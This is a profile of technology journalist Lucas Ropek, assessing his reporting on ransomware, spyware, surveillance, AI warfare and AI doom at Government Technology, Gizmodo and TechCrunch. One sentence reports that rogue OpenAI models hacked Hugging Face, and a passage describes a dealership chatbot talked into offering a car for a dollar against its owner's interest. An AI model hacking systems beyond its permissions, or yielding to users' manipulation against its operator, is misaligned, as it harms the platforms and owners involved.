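# Lucas Ropek: career and reporting on technology and AI

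## Career from local newspapers to Gizmodo and TechCrunch

Lucas Ropek is an American journalist who writes about technology, and lately mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that sell it. He started as a newspaper reporter in Massachusetts and New York, then joined *Government Technology*, a magazine about computing in the public sector. In 2021 he moved to Gizmodo, a technology news site, where he covered computer security, AI and cryptocurrency. By December 2025 he was writing for TechCrunch, a news site about technology companies, start-ups and their investors.

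Most public information about Lucas Ropek's career comes from author biographies that are a few sentences long and contain almost no dates. Ropek's articles fill some of the gaps, because an article about a datable event shows where its writer worked at the time.

### Newspapers and *Government Technology*

Ropek was a newspaper reporter and writer in Massachusetts and New York before he joined Government Technology, according to a short biography on one of the magazine's sister sites. A copy of an older Gizmodo biography, posted on an unrelated website as *Lucas Ropek*, mentions a daily newspaper in Massachusetts, a trade publication in California and a student-years tie to Kenyon College, a liberal arts college in Ohio. The copy is weak evidence because it is on an unrelated site, though it agrees with the magazine's version where the two overlap. Neither biography names a newspaper or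 gives a year for the work, and it is not known whether he worked in Massachusetts or New York first.

The Californian trade publication is almost certainly *Government Technology*, a news outlet for people who run technology for states, counties and cities. Its profile *Jeanne Holm* shows the kind of official it covers. Holm was Los Angeles's deputy chief information officer when COVID-19 arrived, became its chief data officer that May and was a deputy mayor by November. Officials like Holm are also the publication's natural readers, along with companies that want to sell to them.

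Ropek was at the magazine by the spring of 2019. Techwire, a sister publication that reprinted his work, has an author page titled *Lucas Ropek* that summarizes eighteen articles, apparently with the newest first. Several articles are listed below one on San Francisco's May 2019 vote against the use of facial recognition by city agencies. The top article concerns the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. The dates he joined and left the magazine are not on record, but the notes under his articles now describe him as a former staff writer.

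Many of the listed articles are about privacy and surveillance. Ropek followed the California Consumer Privacy Act through a legislative session in which businesses failed to get most of the changes they wanted. He also wrote about a bill to keep facial recognition out of police body cameras, a Los Angeles County programme that uses radio tracking to watch over at-risk adults, and about 3,200 streetlights with sensors that help the police.

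Three articles from 2020 show how he worked. The earliest, from April, is about a ransomware attack on Torrance, a Los Angeles suburb of around 145,000 people. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. After the attack on 1 March, officials told residents that no public data had been exposed. Ropek reported in *Data Leak Complicates Hack Against Torrance*, which Techwire reprinted from the magazine, that the hackers had since put names, birthdays and Social Security numbers online. The ransomware, DoppelPaymer, copies files as well as locking them, and the hackers had taken about 200 gigabytes. They demanded 100 bitcoin, then worth about $680,000, to publish nothing more and hand over the decryption key.

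Ropek called the city's spokesman, Michael Smith, who told him that Torrance had learned of the leak on 20 April. He also quoted Brett Callow, a threat analyst at the security company Emsisoft, who criticized the city's first statement and argued that governments should treat every ransomware attack as a data breach from the start. Ropek credited the ransom figure to another outlet, Bleeping Computer.

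Original reporting rests on the writer's own interviews, documents or observation. An aggregated report is built mainly on another outlet's reporting, a public document or a company statement. The phone calls make the Torrance article original reporting, though its ransom figure is aggregated, which is fairly common. American City & County's *California city hit with cyber attack, hacked data posted online* (2020) reports the same ransom demand but credits a different site, SecurityInfoWatch.

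Ropek's June article for Government Technology, *California University Researching COVID-19 Suffers Cyberattack*, combines his own reporting with another outlet's. A gang using NetWalker ransomware had broken into Michigan State University, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Columbia College Chicago. McKenzie (2020), in *Cyberextortion Threat Evolves*, reported that all three attacks happened within two weeks and that each institution had six days to pay. Ropek obtained a statement from UCSF, which had hired a security firm and gone to the police but would not discuss what the hackers might have taken. The report that they might have stolen data came from Bloomberg News. Callow again supplied the explanation: the gang posts a sample of the stolen files on a "name-and-shame" site and threatens to release the rest.

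Callow saw no evidence of any motive except money, but after attacks on three universities in quick succession, he wondered whether the gang had chosen them deliberately, given the value of COVID-19 research at the time. Ropek was much firmer in his opening sentence, which cited unnamed "recent reports" that hackers were targeting universities engaged in COVID-19 research. Further down, he wrote that Michigan State and Columbia were both doing coronavirus research similar to UCSF's, but he gave no source, and Columbia College Chicago is a college of arts and media. McKenzie's account reads more like a description of ordinary extortion, in which the gang reportedly boasted that the data it held included Social Security numbers.

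Later that year, in Government Technology's *Cities Turn to Open Source Data to Fill Information Gaps*, Ropek described how Los Angeles and Chicago were following public opinion through the pandemic and the protests. Their tool, from the Israeli start-up ZenCity, gathers what people have already posted publicly instead of surveying them ("open source" here means openly available), and an algorithm helps sort the posts by topic, mood and place. Amanda Daflos, the chief innovation officer of Los Angeles, valued it as a way to learn what people were feeling. Derrick Brownlee, a senior technology official in Chicago, said his city had used it to gauge attitudes to masks and find health misinformation. It once identified a cluster of people who reported food poisoning after eating at the same restaurant, and the city sent an inspector.

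Both officials were speaking in a webinar, and the article has no other interviews. The webinar is on the blog of the vendor, Zencity, under the title *How LA and Chicago are Leveraging Tech to Manage Multiple Crises*. Ropek named both the company and the webinar but didn't tell readers of any connection between them. He mentioned that schools and police forces mine social media for signs of trouble, but nobody in the article asks whether residents would mind a city hall reading their posts in bulk. Of the three articles, this one is closest to an aggregated report, since it mainly relays a company's presentation of satisfied customers. Techwire, a sister site, ran an excerpt as *Cities Turn to Open Source Data to Fill Information Gaps*.

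### Gizmodo under two owners

The 2021 date for Ropek's move to Gizmodo comes from the copied biography. It fits the dates of his *Government Technology* articles, but no month is on record, and the current biography on Gizmodo's author page omits the year. That page lists his subjects as cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. The older version also listed "dumb things Elon Musk has said", which shows the change in tone from a magazine for city officials.

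Gizmodo began in 2002 as one of the first technology news blogs. It became famous well beyond technology readers in 2010, when it bought a prototype of Apple's iPhone 4 that Steve Jobs maintained was stolen. Gizmodo calls itself a "news and opinion website" on its About page and promises commentary alongside reporting. A staff writer there can therefore give an opinion in a news story, which a *Government Technology* writer would rarely do.

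Many of Ropek's Gizmodo articles are based on documents written by others. He drew on a failed cryptocurrency exchange's bankruptcy filings to report that it had employed no dedicated security staff. He also covered a leaked American intelligence briefing, according to which a pro-Russian group had hacked a Canadian energy project. In early 2024, he wrote about a report on Boeing, whose employees were confused about safety procedures and afraid of reprisals if they raised problems. That spring, he wrote about a study of investment in AI, and about a hospital whose officials admitted that someone had improperly altered a database used to decide who can receive a transplant.

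By the definition above, these look like aggregated reports, though a summary line cannot confirm it, because a writer who starts from a court filing may still interview people. But the pattern is clear, and it suits a site that publishes quickly on many subjects. The writer finds the one damning page in a long filing and explains it to readers who will never open the original. Any mistake in the source carries over into the story, so a careful reader has to check the filing or study before relying on the details.

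Other articles are closer to criticism. One line at Gizmodo, apparently from 2022, says friends should not let friends ponder artificial intelligence through "subpar television" that has run for too many seasons. In 2024, during a lawsuit between them, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accused a newspaper of hacking. The article's summary line described the accusations as vague and as stretching the meaning of "hacking". Editors often write such lines, so the wording may not be Ropek's. His security reporting, which made up much of his output in these years, combines the same elements.

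Gizmodo was sold while Ropek worked there, as it had been twice in the years before he arrived. Univision, the Spanish-language broadcaster, acquired it in 2016 when it bought Gawker Media, a blog company that a lawsuit by the wrestler Hulk Hogan had driven into bankruptcy, for $135 million. The investment firm Great Hill Partners bought Gizmodo in 2019 and set up G/O Media, which ran it and its sister sites and owned it when Ropek arrived. In June 2024, G/O Media sold Gizmodo to Keleops, a Swiss publisher that already owned several French technology titles. According to *Gizmodo has been sold for the third time in 8 years* (2024), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, Keleops did not disclose the price. G/O Media's chief executive, Jim Spanfeller, told staff that it was substantially more than the 2019 price.

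The more important term for employees was a promise about jobs. In *Tech news site Gizmodo sold to European company*, Roush (2024) relayed The Daily Beast's account of a memo in which Spanfeller listed Keleops's agreement to keep the entire staff among the reasons for accepting the offer. Jean-Guillaume Kleis, who runs Keleops, welcomed the whole editorial team in a press release published in TheWrap's *G/O Media Sells Gizmodo to European Tech Media Company Keleops*. That same month, Gizmodo announced it was looking to hire.

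A year later Keleops also bought Kotaku, a video game site, from G/O Media. Axios' *G/O Media sells Kotaku to Gizmodo owner Keleops* (2025) reports Kleis's statement that Gizmodo's total audience had grown by 400%. More than half of the company's revenue comes from affiliate deals, in which a retailer such as Amazon pays a publisher for sending it customers. The growth figure comes from the owner, but it gives no sign that the site was in decline, and none of the coverage of either sale links the new ownership to Ropek's departure.

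### The move to TechCrunch

Ropek stayed for more than a year under Keleops. The most recent summary lines on his main Gizmodo author page are undated, but some match events of August 2025. One is about criticism of the "health czar" over an attack on a health agency, which fits Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and the shooting at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on 8 August. Another is about a film company insisting that it is "not out of the game yet", which fits Kodak's denial that month that it was about to close.

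The gap ends on 15 December 2025, the date of a TechCrunch article about Chai Discovery, a company that had raised $130 million to design drugs with AI. Live Forever Club, a membership site, lists the article under Ropek's name in its profile *Lucas Ropek*, last updated two days later. The profile is a poor source because its praise is generic, it has him writing regularly for TechCrunch and Gizmodo at the same time, and it gives no starting date. The dated article is better evidence. Together with the Gizmodo evidence, it 
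places the move between mid-August and mid-December 2025, though the exact day is unknown.

Gizmodo's pages are inconsistent about whether Ropek still works there. His author page has "Staff Reporter" at the top and, directly underneath, a sentence describing him as "previously a staff writer". The site's undated staff list still has him as a staff reporter. Most likely nobody has updated the list, since an editor would add "previously" on purpose after someone has left.

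Feedbagel's *Lucas Ropek*, an automatic index of news feeds, suggests that he was still at TechCrunch around July 2026. It lists 49 articles, but that total is too high because it counts many of them twice, once for each of two TechCrunch feeds. The entries cover just over a week and are mostly about AI companies, including stories on a new family of OpenAI models, a coding model from Meta, and an Anthropic advertisement that was unsettling its viewers.

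## Reporting on hacking, surveillance and technology policy at Gizmodo

Much of Ropek's work at Gizmodo between 2022 and 2025 concerns spyware sellers, police forces, hackers and armies. The thirteen articles below come from those years. Gizmodo's pages for these articles don't name him, but the summaries of twelve appear word for word on his author pages. The other article, on the EU's AI law, matches a summary there only in subject.

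### NSO Group

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells spyware, software that secretly collects data from a person's phone or computer. Its best-known product, Pegasus, breaks into mobile phones. NSO sells to governments, some of which have used Pegasus against journalists and activists. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so American firms needed a special licence to supply it. The restriction hurt NSO because it relied on American technology companies such as Amazon.

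By about June 2022 NSO was struggling to pay its staff. In Gizmodo's *Here’s Why the World’s Most Infamous Spyware Maker Is Broke*, Ropek relayed a Financial Times report that NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, had hoped to recover by selling to customers that an internal committee, since disbanded, had classed as "elevated-risk". Hulio proposed this to executives of Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm that was winding up the private equity fund behind NSO, and they rejected it.

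Ropek sarcastically suggested that a company that cannot make money without some of the world's worst governments might want a different strategy. He admitted he did not know which countries Hulio had in mind. He also called the plan new, although the consultants' lawyers had put their refusal in writing the previous December. Hulio stepped down that August, and NSO announced that it would focus on NATO countries, according to IT Brew's *NSO Group CEO to step down amid sanctions, scandal* (2022).

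In June 2022, L3Harris, a large American defence contractor, emerged as a possible buyer for NSO. The newsletter Intelligence Online broke the story, but Ropek did a good deal of his own reporting for Gizmodo's *White House Warns Major Defense Contractor Against Acquiring NSO’s Infamous Spyware Firm*. A senior White House official told him by email that NSO's products posed a serious counterintelligence risk, but did not explain the risk. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, explained it in an interview. He said that former Israeli intelligence officers write NSO's code, and that an agency with secrets to protect should not depend on another country's spies for its tools. He also worried that NSO might try to sell to local American police if federal agencies found its products too risky.

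The article sets the White House against the two companies, but Security Boulevard's *US Gov’t Flip-Flops on NSO Group Sale to L3Harris* (2022) quotes a later account in which five people familiar with the talks said American intelligence officials quietly supported the purchase. L3Harris ended the talks that July, according to Access Now's *Stop the deal* (2022).

Ropek returned to NSO in spring 2023 with Gizmodo's *Jeb Bush’s Company Discussed Selling Shady Spyware to Cops*. The article was also based on Financial Times reporting, to which Ropek mostly added mockery of the Bush family. In 2020, Finback Investment Partners, the private equity firm of former Florida governor Jeb Bush, discussed buying 5% of a company that sold NSO's products in the United States. Bush would have promoted NSO to the press and to customers. Finback could have earned another 5% if Bush and Jack Oliver, an adviser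 to the surveillance contractor Palantir, brought in up to $50 million in new sales, but no deal followed.

The summary line describes the intended customers as US police, but the article names the FBI and the CIA, and the CIA is not a police force. Ropek also wrote that NSO's supporters "soldiered on" despite the 2021 blacklisting and gave the Finback deal as his example, but the talks over that deal took place a year before the blacklisting.

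NSO still wants American police as customers, according to TechSpot. It has had American owners since October 2025, a group of investors that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported was led by Robert Simonds, founder of the studio STX Entertainment. That month a court barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users but cut the damages it owed to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The ban may not have worked, since WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said in June 2026 that NSO was still targeting its users (Bell, 2026, *WhatsApp says spyware maker NSO Group is still targeting its users*). Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports another victim from the same year, the rector of the University of Belgrade.

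### Surveillance by police and schools

Police in the Indian city of Pune arrested a group of left-wing activists in 2018 and accused them of conspiring to overthrow the government. The evidence against one of them, Rona Wilson, included a document on his laptop that seemed to describe a plot to kill the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Arsenal Consulting, a forensics firm, concluded that hackers had planted it along with 31 other files. One clue was that the version of Microsoft Word that produced the document had never been on Wilson's computer.

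Gizmodo's *Indian Cops in Cahoots With Hackers Who Planted Evidence*, from June 2022, summarizes a Wired report on researchers' later findings. In at least three hacked email accounts, including Wilson's, the intruder had added a recovery address and phone number that would let them back in if the owner changed the password. The recovery addresses contained the full name of a Pune police official who had played a large part in the case.

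Ropek told readers that the idea of police framing people by hacking should "freak you out". He did little checking of his own beyond messaging the Pune police, but he credited the findings to the researchers and quoted a defence lawyer who still wanted independent corroboration. Indian officials deny any involvement. Tom Hegel, a security expert who reviewed the evidence, called the case for fabrication "a slam-dunk" in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

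Gizmodo's *Surveillance Tech Didn’t Stop the Uvalde Massacre* is more Ropek's own work. He wrote it within days of the May 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers. He used the school district's security page to identify what the district had bought or set up: a visitor screening system, software that scanned students' social media, an app for reporting bullies, and "threat assessment" teams. The district had doubled its security budget over several years. The measures were in line with recommendations that Governor Greg Abbott had published after another Texas school shooting in 2018.

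Ropek argued that none of it seemed to matter. The gunman was not a student, and he announced the attack only in private messages half an hour beforehand. That explains why the social media software missed him, but not what happened with the visitor system, which is meant to screen outsiders. Jason Kelley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Ropek that students may grow up feeling they need surveillance to be safe, even if it does not protect them. One shooting cannot show whether such tools ever work, and Ropek ended with questions without drawing a conclusion. The Hill's *Uvalde schools set to use AI gun detection system* describes the district's later plan to use software that watches its camera feeds for guns.

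In February 2024, Ropek summarized a Washington Post investigation in his Gizmodo article *The FBI Is Using Push Notifications to Catch Sexual Predators*. When someone signs up for an app that sends alerts, a company such as Apple stores an identifier called a push token. Investigators can request the information linked to that token to identify an anonymous user. The Post found at least 130 search warrants for such data in 14 states. Ropek gave little opinion of his own on the practice, but cited critics who warned that police could use it against political activists or women seeking abortions.

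Ropek's summary makes the method look more productive than the Post's figures do. He wrote that the FBI used the data to implicate suspects in those cases, whereas the Post had found at least four cases in which push tokens led to arrests. The Post's report, which the Bend Bulletin reprinted as *The FBI's new tactic*, also included an assurance that Ropek left out, from a Justice Department spokesman who said investigators comply with the Constitution. One person in the report warned, less than a year before a new administration took office, that people who trusted the current government might not trust the next one.

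Ropek is far harsher in Gizmodo's *Yikes, the U.S. Is Now Using Facial Recognition Rigged Drones*, which covers military rather than police use. New Scientist had found a US Air Force contract worth $729,056 for face-recognition software to run on small drones, partly for special operations. Ropek called the units that might use it "goon squads" and predicted that readers' worst science-fiction nightmares would come true. But the contract does not show that the Air Force has flown drones with the software, and Ropek conceded that little was known about its use. Biometric Update's *US military says it can put facial recognition into robot drones* describes the same discovery as a new capability.

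### Breaches and privacy tools

At *Government Technology*, Ropek had covered ransomware by calling officials and analysts. His spring 2023 Gizmodo article on the attack on Minneapolis's public schools, *Hackers Leaked Minneapolis Students’ Psychological Reports, Allegations of Abuse*, instead relied almost entirely on reporting by NBC News, which had looked at about 500 of some 200,000 leaked files. The files appeared to include mental health records, details of children with special needs, and a student's allegation of sexual abuse by a bus driver. The gang, Medusa, spread them on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and its own leak site. Ropek noted that NBC had not verified the files, and he offered almost no opinion.

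Ropek wrongly dated the Minneapolis schools hack to March and the leak to "this week". The breach happened in February, and the files were online by 23 March, when Axios' *Hackers post Minneapolis schools data* (2023) reported that the district had refused to pay a $1 million ransom. The district later notified more than 105,000 people, according to Michigan Public (2024).

The other two articles are about companies that promise to keep data away from intruders and governments. Mullvad, a Swedish firm, runs a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a customer's internet traffic through the firm's servers. On 18 April 2023 police arrived at its office with a warrant to seize computers containing customer data. Mullvad argued that it had no such data, and the police left with nothing. Gizmodo's *Cops Serve VPN Maker Search Warrant for Data It Doesn’t Collect* relies on the company's blog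 post, which also promotes its service. The Swedish police had not answered Ropek's questions by publication.

Ropek compared the case with that of another provider, PureVPN, whose records helped US authorities arrest a cyberstalker in 2017. He approved of the arrest but argued that a VPN company that logs its users defeats the purpose of a VPN. Mullvad's account has held up fairly well. In a later television report that Mullvad quoted, the Swedish police did not dispute its claim that the data did not exist. A German prosecutor linked the search to a 2021 blackmail attack on local government bodies.

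Gizmodo's *Proton Expands Its Privacy Ecosystem With a Password Manager* is an interview with Andy Yen, the head of Proton, which is best known for encrypted email. Yen was promoting a new password manager and was scathing about his larger rivals. He said Apple blocks other companies' trackers so that it can mine the data for its own advertising business. Ropek shared some of this scepticism and wrote of Apple's "glaring violations" of privacy, but he did not press Yen on the limits of Proton's own service, and the article includes no response from Apple or Meta. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Proton Mail is not for anonymity* describes some of those limits. It notes that Proton does not encrypt an email's subject line and advises most users to assume that others can identify them.

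### Governments and AI

In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US military had used AI to help find targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, and used computer vision, which trains algorithms to recognise objects in images. Ropek covered the story for Gizmodo in *U.S. Is Reportedly Using AI to Decide Where to Drop Bombs*. He called the trend "arguably disturbing", compared it with Israel's use of AI in Gaza, and ended with a sarcastic passage on how convenient it would be to blame a software glitch when a bomb kills the wrong person. Quartz ran the article without those opinions.

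"Decide" is too strong for what Bloomberg described. TechSpot reported that Schuyler Moore, the official Bloomberg quoted, also said that a human checks every step involving AI. Ropek left that out, although he mentioned human review in the Israeli case.

His worry about blame looks more justified now than it did then. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as a civilian the US military accepted it had killed in those strikes. The military has not blamed the software. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, and then that there was no way of knowing whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes Moore had described.

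Gizmodo's *It Sure Looks Like Governments Want to Let AI Surveillance Run Wild* (2023) has more of Ropek's own argument. EU negotiators had just agreed on the AI Act, a broad law on artificial intelligence. It restricted live facial recognition in public places but let police use it for certain purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, with a judge's approval. Christoph Schmon of the EFF compared the restrictions to Swiss cheese. Damini Satija of Amnesty International told Ropek that governments often use national security exemptions to build large surveillance systems. She also objected that European companies could still export tools the law banned at home.

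Ropek agreed with them and asked why regulators, if they cared so much about AI safety, had not made police surveillance their first priority. The question is fair, but he overstated his case when he wrote that regulators had chosen to "ignore" the most dangerous uses, since his own article lists conditions on police use. He also wrongly described "high-risk" systems as banned. The Act allows them under conditions and bans a separate list of practices.

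Later events mostly support the critics. In Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, the German lawmaker Svenja Hahn complained that a later text let police run facial recognition on recorded images without court approval. Investigate Europe found that France had lobbied for police exceptions. But EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* credits official guidelines with closing a dangerous loophole on national security, Satija's particular concern.

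The most recent of the thirteen, Gizmodo's *U.S. Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips*, is from August 2025. Reuters had reported that US authorities were hiding location trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers who broke the export rules on China. Ropek obtained a statement from the chipmaker Nvidia that it does not put secret trackers in its products. This does not contradict Reuters, which described trackers placed by the authorities.

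Ropek likened the practice to the National Security Agency's secret "backdoors" in exported routers. The comparison is exaggerated, because these trackers show where a shipment goes, while a backdoor gives a spy access to the buyer's communications. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) is calmer and notes that American law enforcement has used location trackers this way for decades. China's state news agency, Xinhua, responded within days that the trackers showed the "instincts of a surveillance empire", according to Daily Sabah (2025).

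### Original and aggregated articles

The Uvalde, Proton and AI Act articles are original reporting, and the AI Act article depends on Ropek's exchanges with Satija and Schmon. The L3Harris article started from another outlet's scoop, but the White House email and the Scott-Railton interview make it largely original. The other nine are aggregated. Two come from the Financial Times, one from Mullvad's own statement, and the rest from Wired, the Washington Post, New Scientist, NBC, Bloomberg and Reuters. Ropek sought comment for four of those nine, and the articles include a reply only from Nvidia.

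## Gizmodo articles on AI doom, journalism and work

Three of Ropek's Gizmodo articles from 2023 deal with the largest fears about AI, that it could wipe out humanity and that it will take most people's jobs. Two came out in April, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the third in December. By then he had gone from being half-worried by talk of extinction to dismissing it.

### Seven warnings

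Gizmodo's *7 Times Smart People Said AI Would Spin Out of Control* is a slideshow of quotations. It dates from about 20 April 2023, an estimate based on its place on Gizmodo's author page, directly below the Mullvad article and a little above a story on Netflix's decision that week to stop renting DVDs.

The slideshow opens with two Oxford researchers who had testified to a committee of the British House of Commons. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, told the members that superhuman AI "could kill everyone" and that governments should regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning, thought the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons were comparable. The next entry is a survey, reported in Stanford's AI Index, in which more than a third of AI researchers were concerned about a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI,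 is included for telling the television host Tucker Carlson that AI could destroy civilisation. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, had signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the largest models. The other people featured are Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission; the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, together with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger; and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

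Not all of them said AI would "destroy us all", as the headline puts it. Khan was talking about fraud. Wozniak said in early May that he wasn't worried about AI itself, only about what the wrong people might do with it, according to Fortune (2023). The passage Ropek quoted from the Stanford report is about biased systems that make things up and doesn't mention nuclear-scale disaster. Hawking did predict the end of the human race in a 2014 BBC interview, but his full sentence, as quoted by Snopes, was about "full artificial intelligence". Ropek dropped the word "full", so the warning reads as if it covered chatbots.

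In his introduction, Ropek asked whether the fear was hype and told readers to decide for themselves, but his asides favoured taking it seriously. He wrote that if even Kissinger was worried, "maybe we should be too", and he closed the last slide, *Stephen Hawking*, by suggesting that people heed the warning. He quoted no sceptics. The case rests almost entirely on the standing of the people quoted. Only Hawking explains how the disaster would happen: an AI that could redesign itself would improve ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up.

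### Journalists and automation

About a week later, Gizmodo published Ropek's *After the Death of BuzzFeed News*, a much longer piece and his most sustained argument on record. In it he urged journalists to treat AI as an "existential threat", meaning a threat to their occupation, not to the species. He wrote that BuzzFeed had shut its newsroom "last week", and RealClearBooks' *BuzzFeed and the Empty Hunt for Scoops* (2023) said the same on 24 April. He also placed layoffs at the news site Insider in the previous week, and Ingram's *Does the end of BuzzFeed News mean the death of social journalism?* dates those to 20 April. So the essay belongs to the week of 24 April.

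Ropek began with layoffs at publishers that were also turning to AI. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, promised "AI enhancements" in his email to the staff who were about to lose their jobs. Insider had just announced an AI trial when it cut 10% of its staff. CNET, a technology site, had secretly used AI to write explainers full of errors before it also cut 10% of its staff. Its editor-in-chief then took charge of AI content strategy. CNET denied that the layoffs were connected to AI, but Ropek was unconvinced. He also quoted executives' statements to investors, including one from the finance chief of Gannett, a newspaper company, who thought AI could help it save at least $220 million a year.

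Ropek then extended his argument to work in general, saying that companies want generative AI so that they can spend less on labour. He cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that automation could "impact" up to a quarter of workers in the United States and Europe, and a McKinsey forecast that some 400 million people would be displaced worldwide. He thought journalists were especially exposed because of private equity's influence over the news business. A 2022 New York University study had found that when private equity firms ran local newspapers, national stories displaced local ones, and voters knew less about local policy and participated less in politics. Ropek expected such owners to use AI to cut costs further, and he thought reporters would end up editing an algorithm's output.

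Many technology executives favour universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, as a remedy. Ropek called it "quite stupid", along with the left-wing dream of a fully automated life of leisure. He argued that Congress would never pass UBI, that the payments would not support a middle-class life, and that many Americans would struggle without work to give them a place in the world. He described executives' promotion of UBI as a "PR dodge" to keep the public calm until their products had become indispensable. Instead, he wanted journalists to unionise before the cuts reached them and governments to write rules that protect workers from displacement.

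The link between the layoffs and AI is the weakest part of Ropek's argument. In the sentence he quoted, Peretti was promising to bring AI to BuzzFeed's sales process, not to its reporting, and Ropek conceded that executives had avoided explicitly mentioning layoffs when they discussed AI with investors. RealClearBooks offers a simpler explanation, that BuzzFeed News never had a viable business model. It had no print edition and depended on venture capital that was always going to run out. Still, Ropek had read the company's direction correctly, even if AI did not cause the closure. The Standard's *What will happen when AI takes jobs* reports that less than two weeks after closing the division, which employed around 60 journalists, Peretti was telling investors how the company was embracing AI.

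Halfway through the article, he assured readers that generative AI threatened their jobs, but near the end he admitted that he might be guilty of "pessimistic alarmism" and that AI might be a passing fad. The union contract he recommended, with rules on automation, would be worth having even if automation arrived slowly.

Despite turning to AI, BuzzFeed lost $57.3 million in 2025 and warned of "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business, according to a Futurism report quoted in disassociated's *Buzzfeed facing bankruptcy after AI gamble unravels* (2026). Ropek had assumed that automation would at least make money for the owners.

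In July 2023 his own employer, G/O Media, which then owned Gizmodo, tried the same thing by running articles written by AI. One, under the byline "Gizmodo Bot", was meant to list Star Wars films and series chronologically but got the order wrong and had many other mistakes. Keys (2023) reported that an editor at io9, Gizmodo's entertainment section, said the editorial staff had no part in it. Employees quoted in Techdirt's *G/O Media Execs Full Speed Ahead On Injecting Half-Cooked ‘AI’* had learned of the plan on the day the articles appeared. Spanfeller, G/O's chief executive, said that the company would not use AI to replace its staff and hoped to hire more journalists. The staff did not believe him, and G/O later did replace Gizmodo's Spanish-language staff with machine translation, which quickly mangled several articles, according to Futurism. This closely matches Ropek's prediction in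 April that an owner would accept a worse product because it needs fewer people.

By 2026 an AI-written article could also beat reporters to a story. OpenAI employees had told a conference new details about how rogue OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026), citing Wired's own account, reports that Wired was one of the quickest outlets to cover them, but that RuntimeWire, a site with no staff writers, was more than three hours faster.

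Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, published after Ropek left and not credited to him, explains how RuntimeWire got the story first. Its founder, the investor Ryan Merket, saw a photograph on X from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that included a QR code for the event's live captions. Merket captured the transcript and fed it to his software, which researched, drafted, edited and fact-checked the article. Gizmodo found the result flat and mechanical, a play-by-play with no insight.

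A person spotted the opening, and the words were already on a public caption stream, so the software's contribution was to write them up quickly. That is a narrower skill than reporting, but a good deal of technology news, including much of Ropek's aggregated work at Gizmodo, consists of writing up what companies announce. RuntimeWire was also advertising for a contract writer who is "comfortable being assisted by AI tools", which sounds like the job he dreaded in 2023.

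### The case against doom

Ropek worried that AI would compete with people for jobs but did not see it as much of a threat to humanity. Gizmodo's *AI's World-Ending Capabilities Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (December 2023) is a weekly AI news roundup that opens with a short argument. The introduction is unsigned, and its attribution to Ropek is based on his author page. The summary line there uses the term "AI doomerism", an often dismissive name for the view that AI may destroy humanity.

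Ropek wrote that AI would pose no threat to humanity "anytime soon", though people in Silicon Valley liked to claim it could end the world as we know it. He said the week's news showed why they were wrong. Existing products, he wrote, failed at their limited tasks about half the time, and often did nothing revolutionary when they did work.

The roundup is mixed evidence for this. Its best example is Ropek's item on a Californian car dealership's chatbot, which bored web users had tricked into offering a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. But his colleague Maxwell Zeff described a new version of the image generator Midjourney as a significant improvement with "shockingly realistic" results, and an unsigned item called an AI music generator impressive and suggested that jingle writers should be a bit nervous. Ropek's other item is about a harm, abuse images in a training dataset, and has no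 bearing on whether the technology is weak.

Even if every item had been about a failure, the list would have supported only a limited conclusion, because weak products in 2023 are evidence about the next year or two and not about the systems of 2035. Cohen had warned of superhuman AI and Hawking of full artificial intelligence. Neither existed when Ropek was writing, so the failings of a car dealer's chatbot could not refute their warnings. The phrase "anytime soon" is consistent with this limit, but his opening goes beyond it by taking one week's news to show that AI could not end the world at all.

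The dollar Tahoe incident can also be used to argue the opposite. The bot failed because strangers could talk it into acting against its owner's interests, not because it was too weak to sell a car. The same fault would do more damage in a more capable system.

Gizmodo's summary line, that "the technology just isn't all that advanced", is now outdated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress with a "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR has found that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles within months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has grown considerably since. Ropek's complaint that AI fails half the time is still true, by definition, of tasks at the limit of a model's horizon, but those tasks are now much longer than they were when he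 wrote.

Greater capability does not by itself make extinction likely. Capable systems would also have to pursue harmful ends, or serve people who do, and then defeat every attempt to stop them. METR's figures don't measure any of this. Experts still disagree about the danger. When The Conversation asked five of them whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. Ropek's short-term forecast has been correct for almost three years, although the reason he gave for it is no longer valid.

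He never explained what had changed since April, when he suggested heeding Hawking, and not much may have. One article is a slideshow and the other is a paragraph above a list of links. Both ran on a site that relies on headlines, and neither is a considered statement of belief.

### Harms already under way

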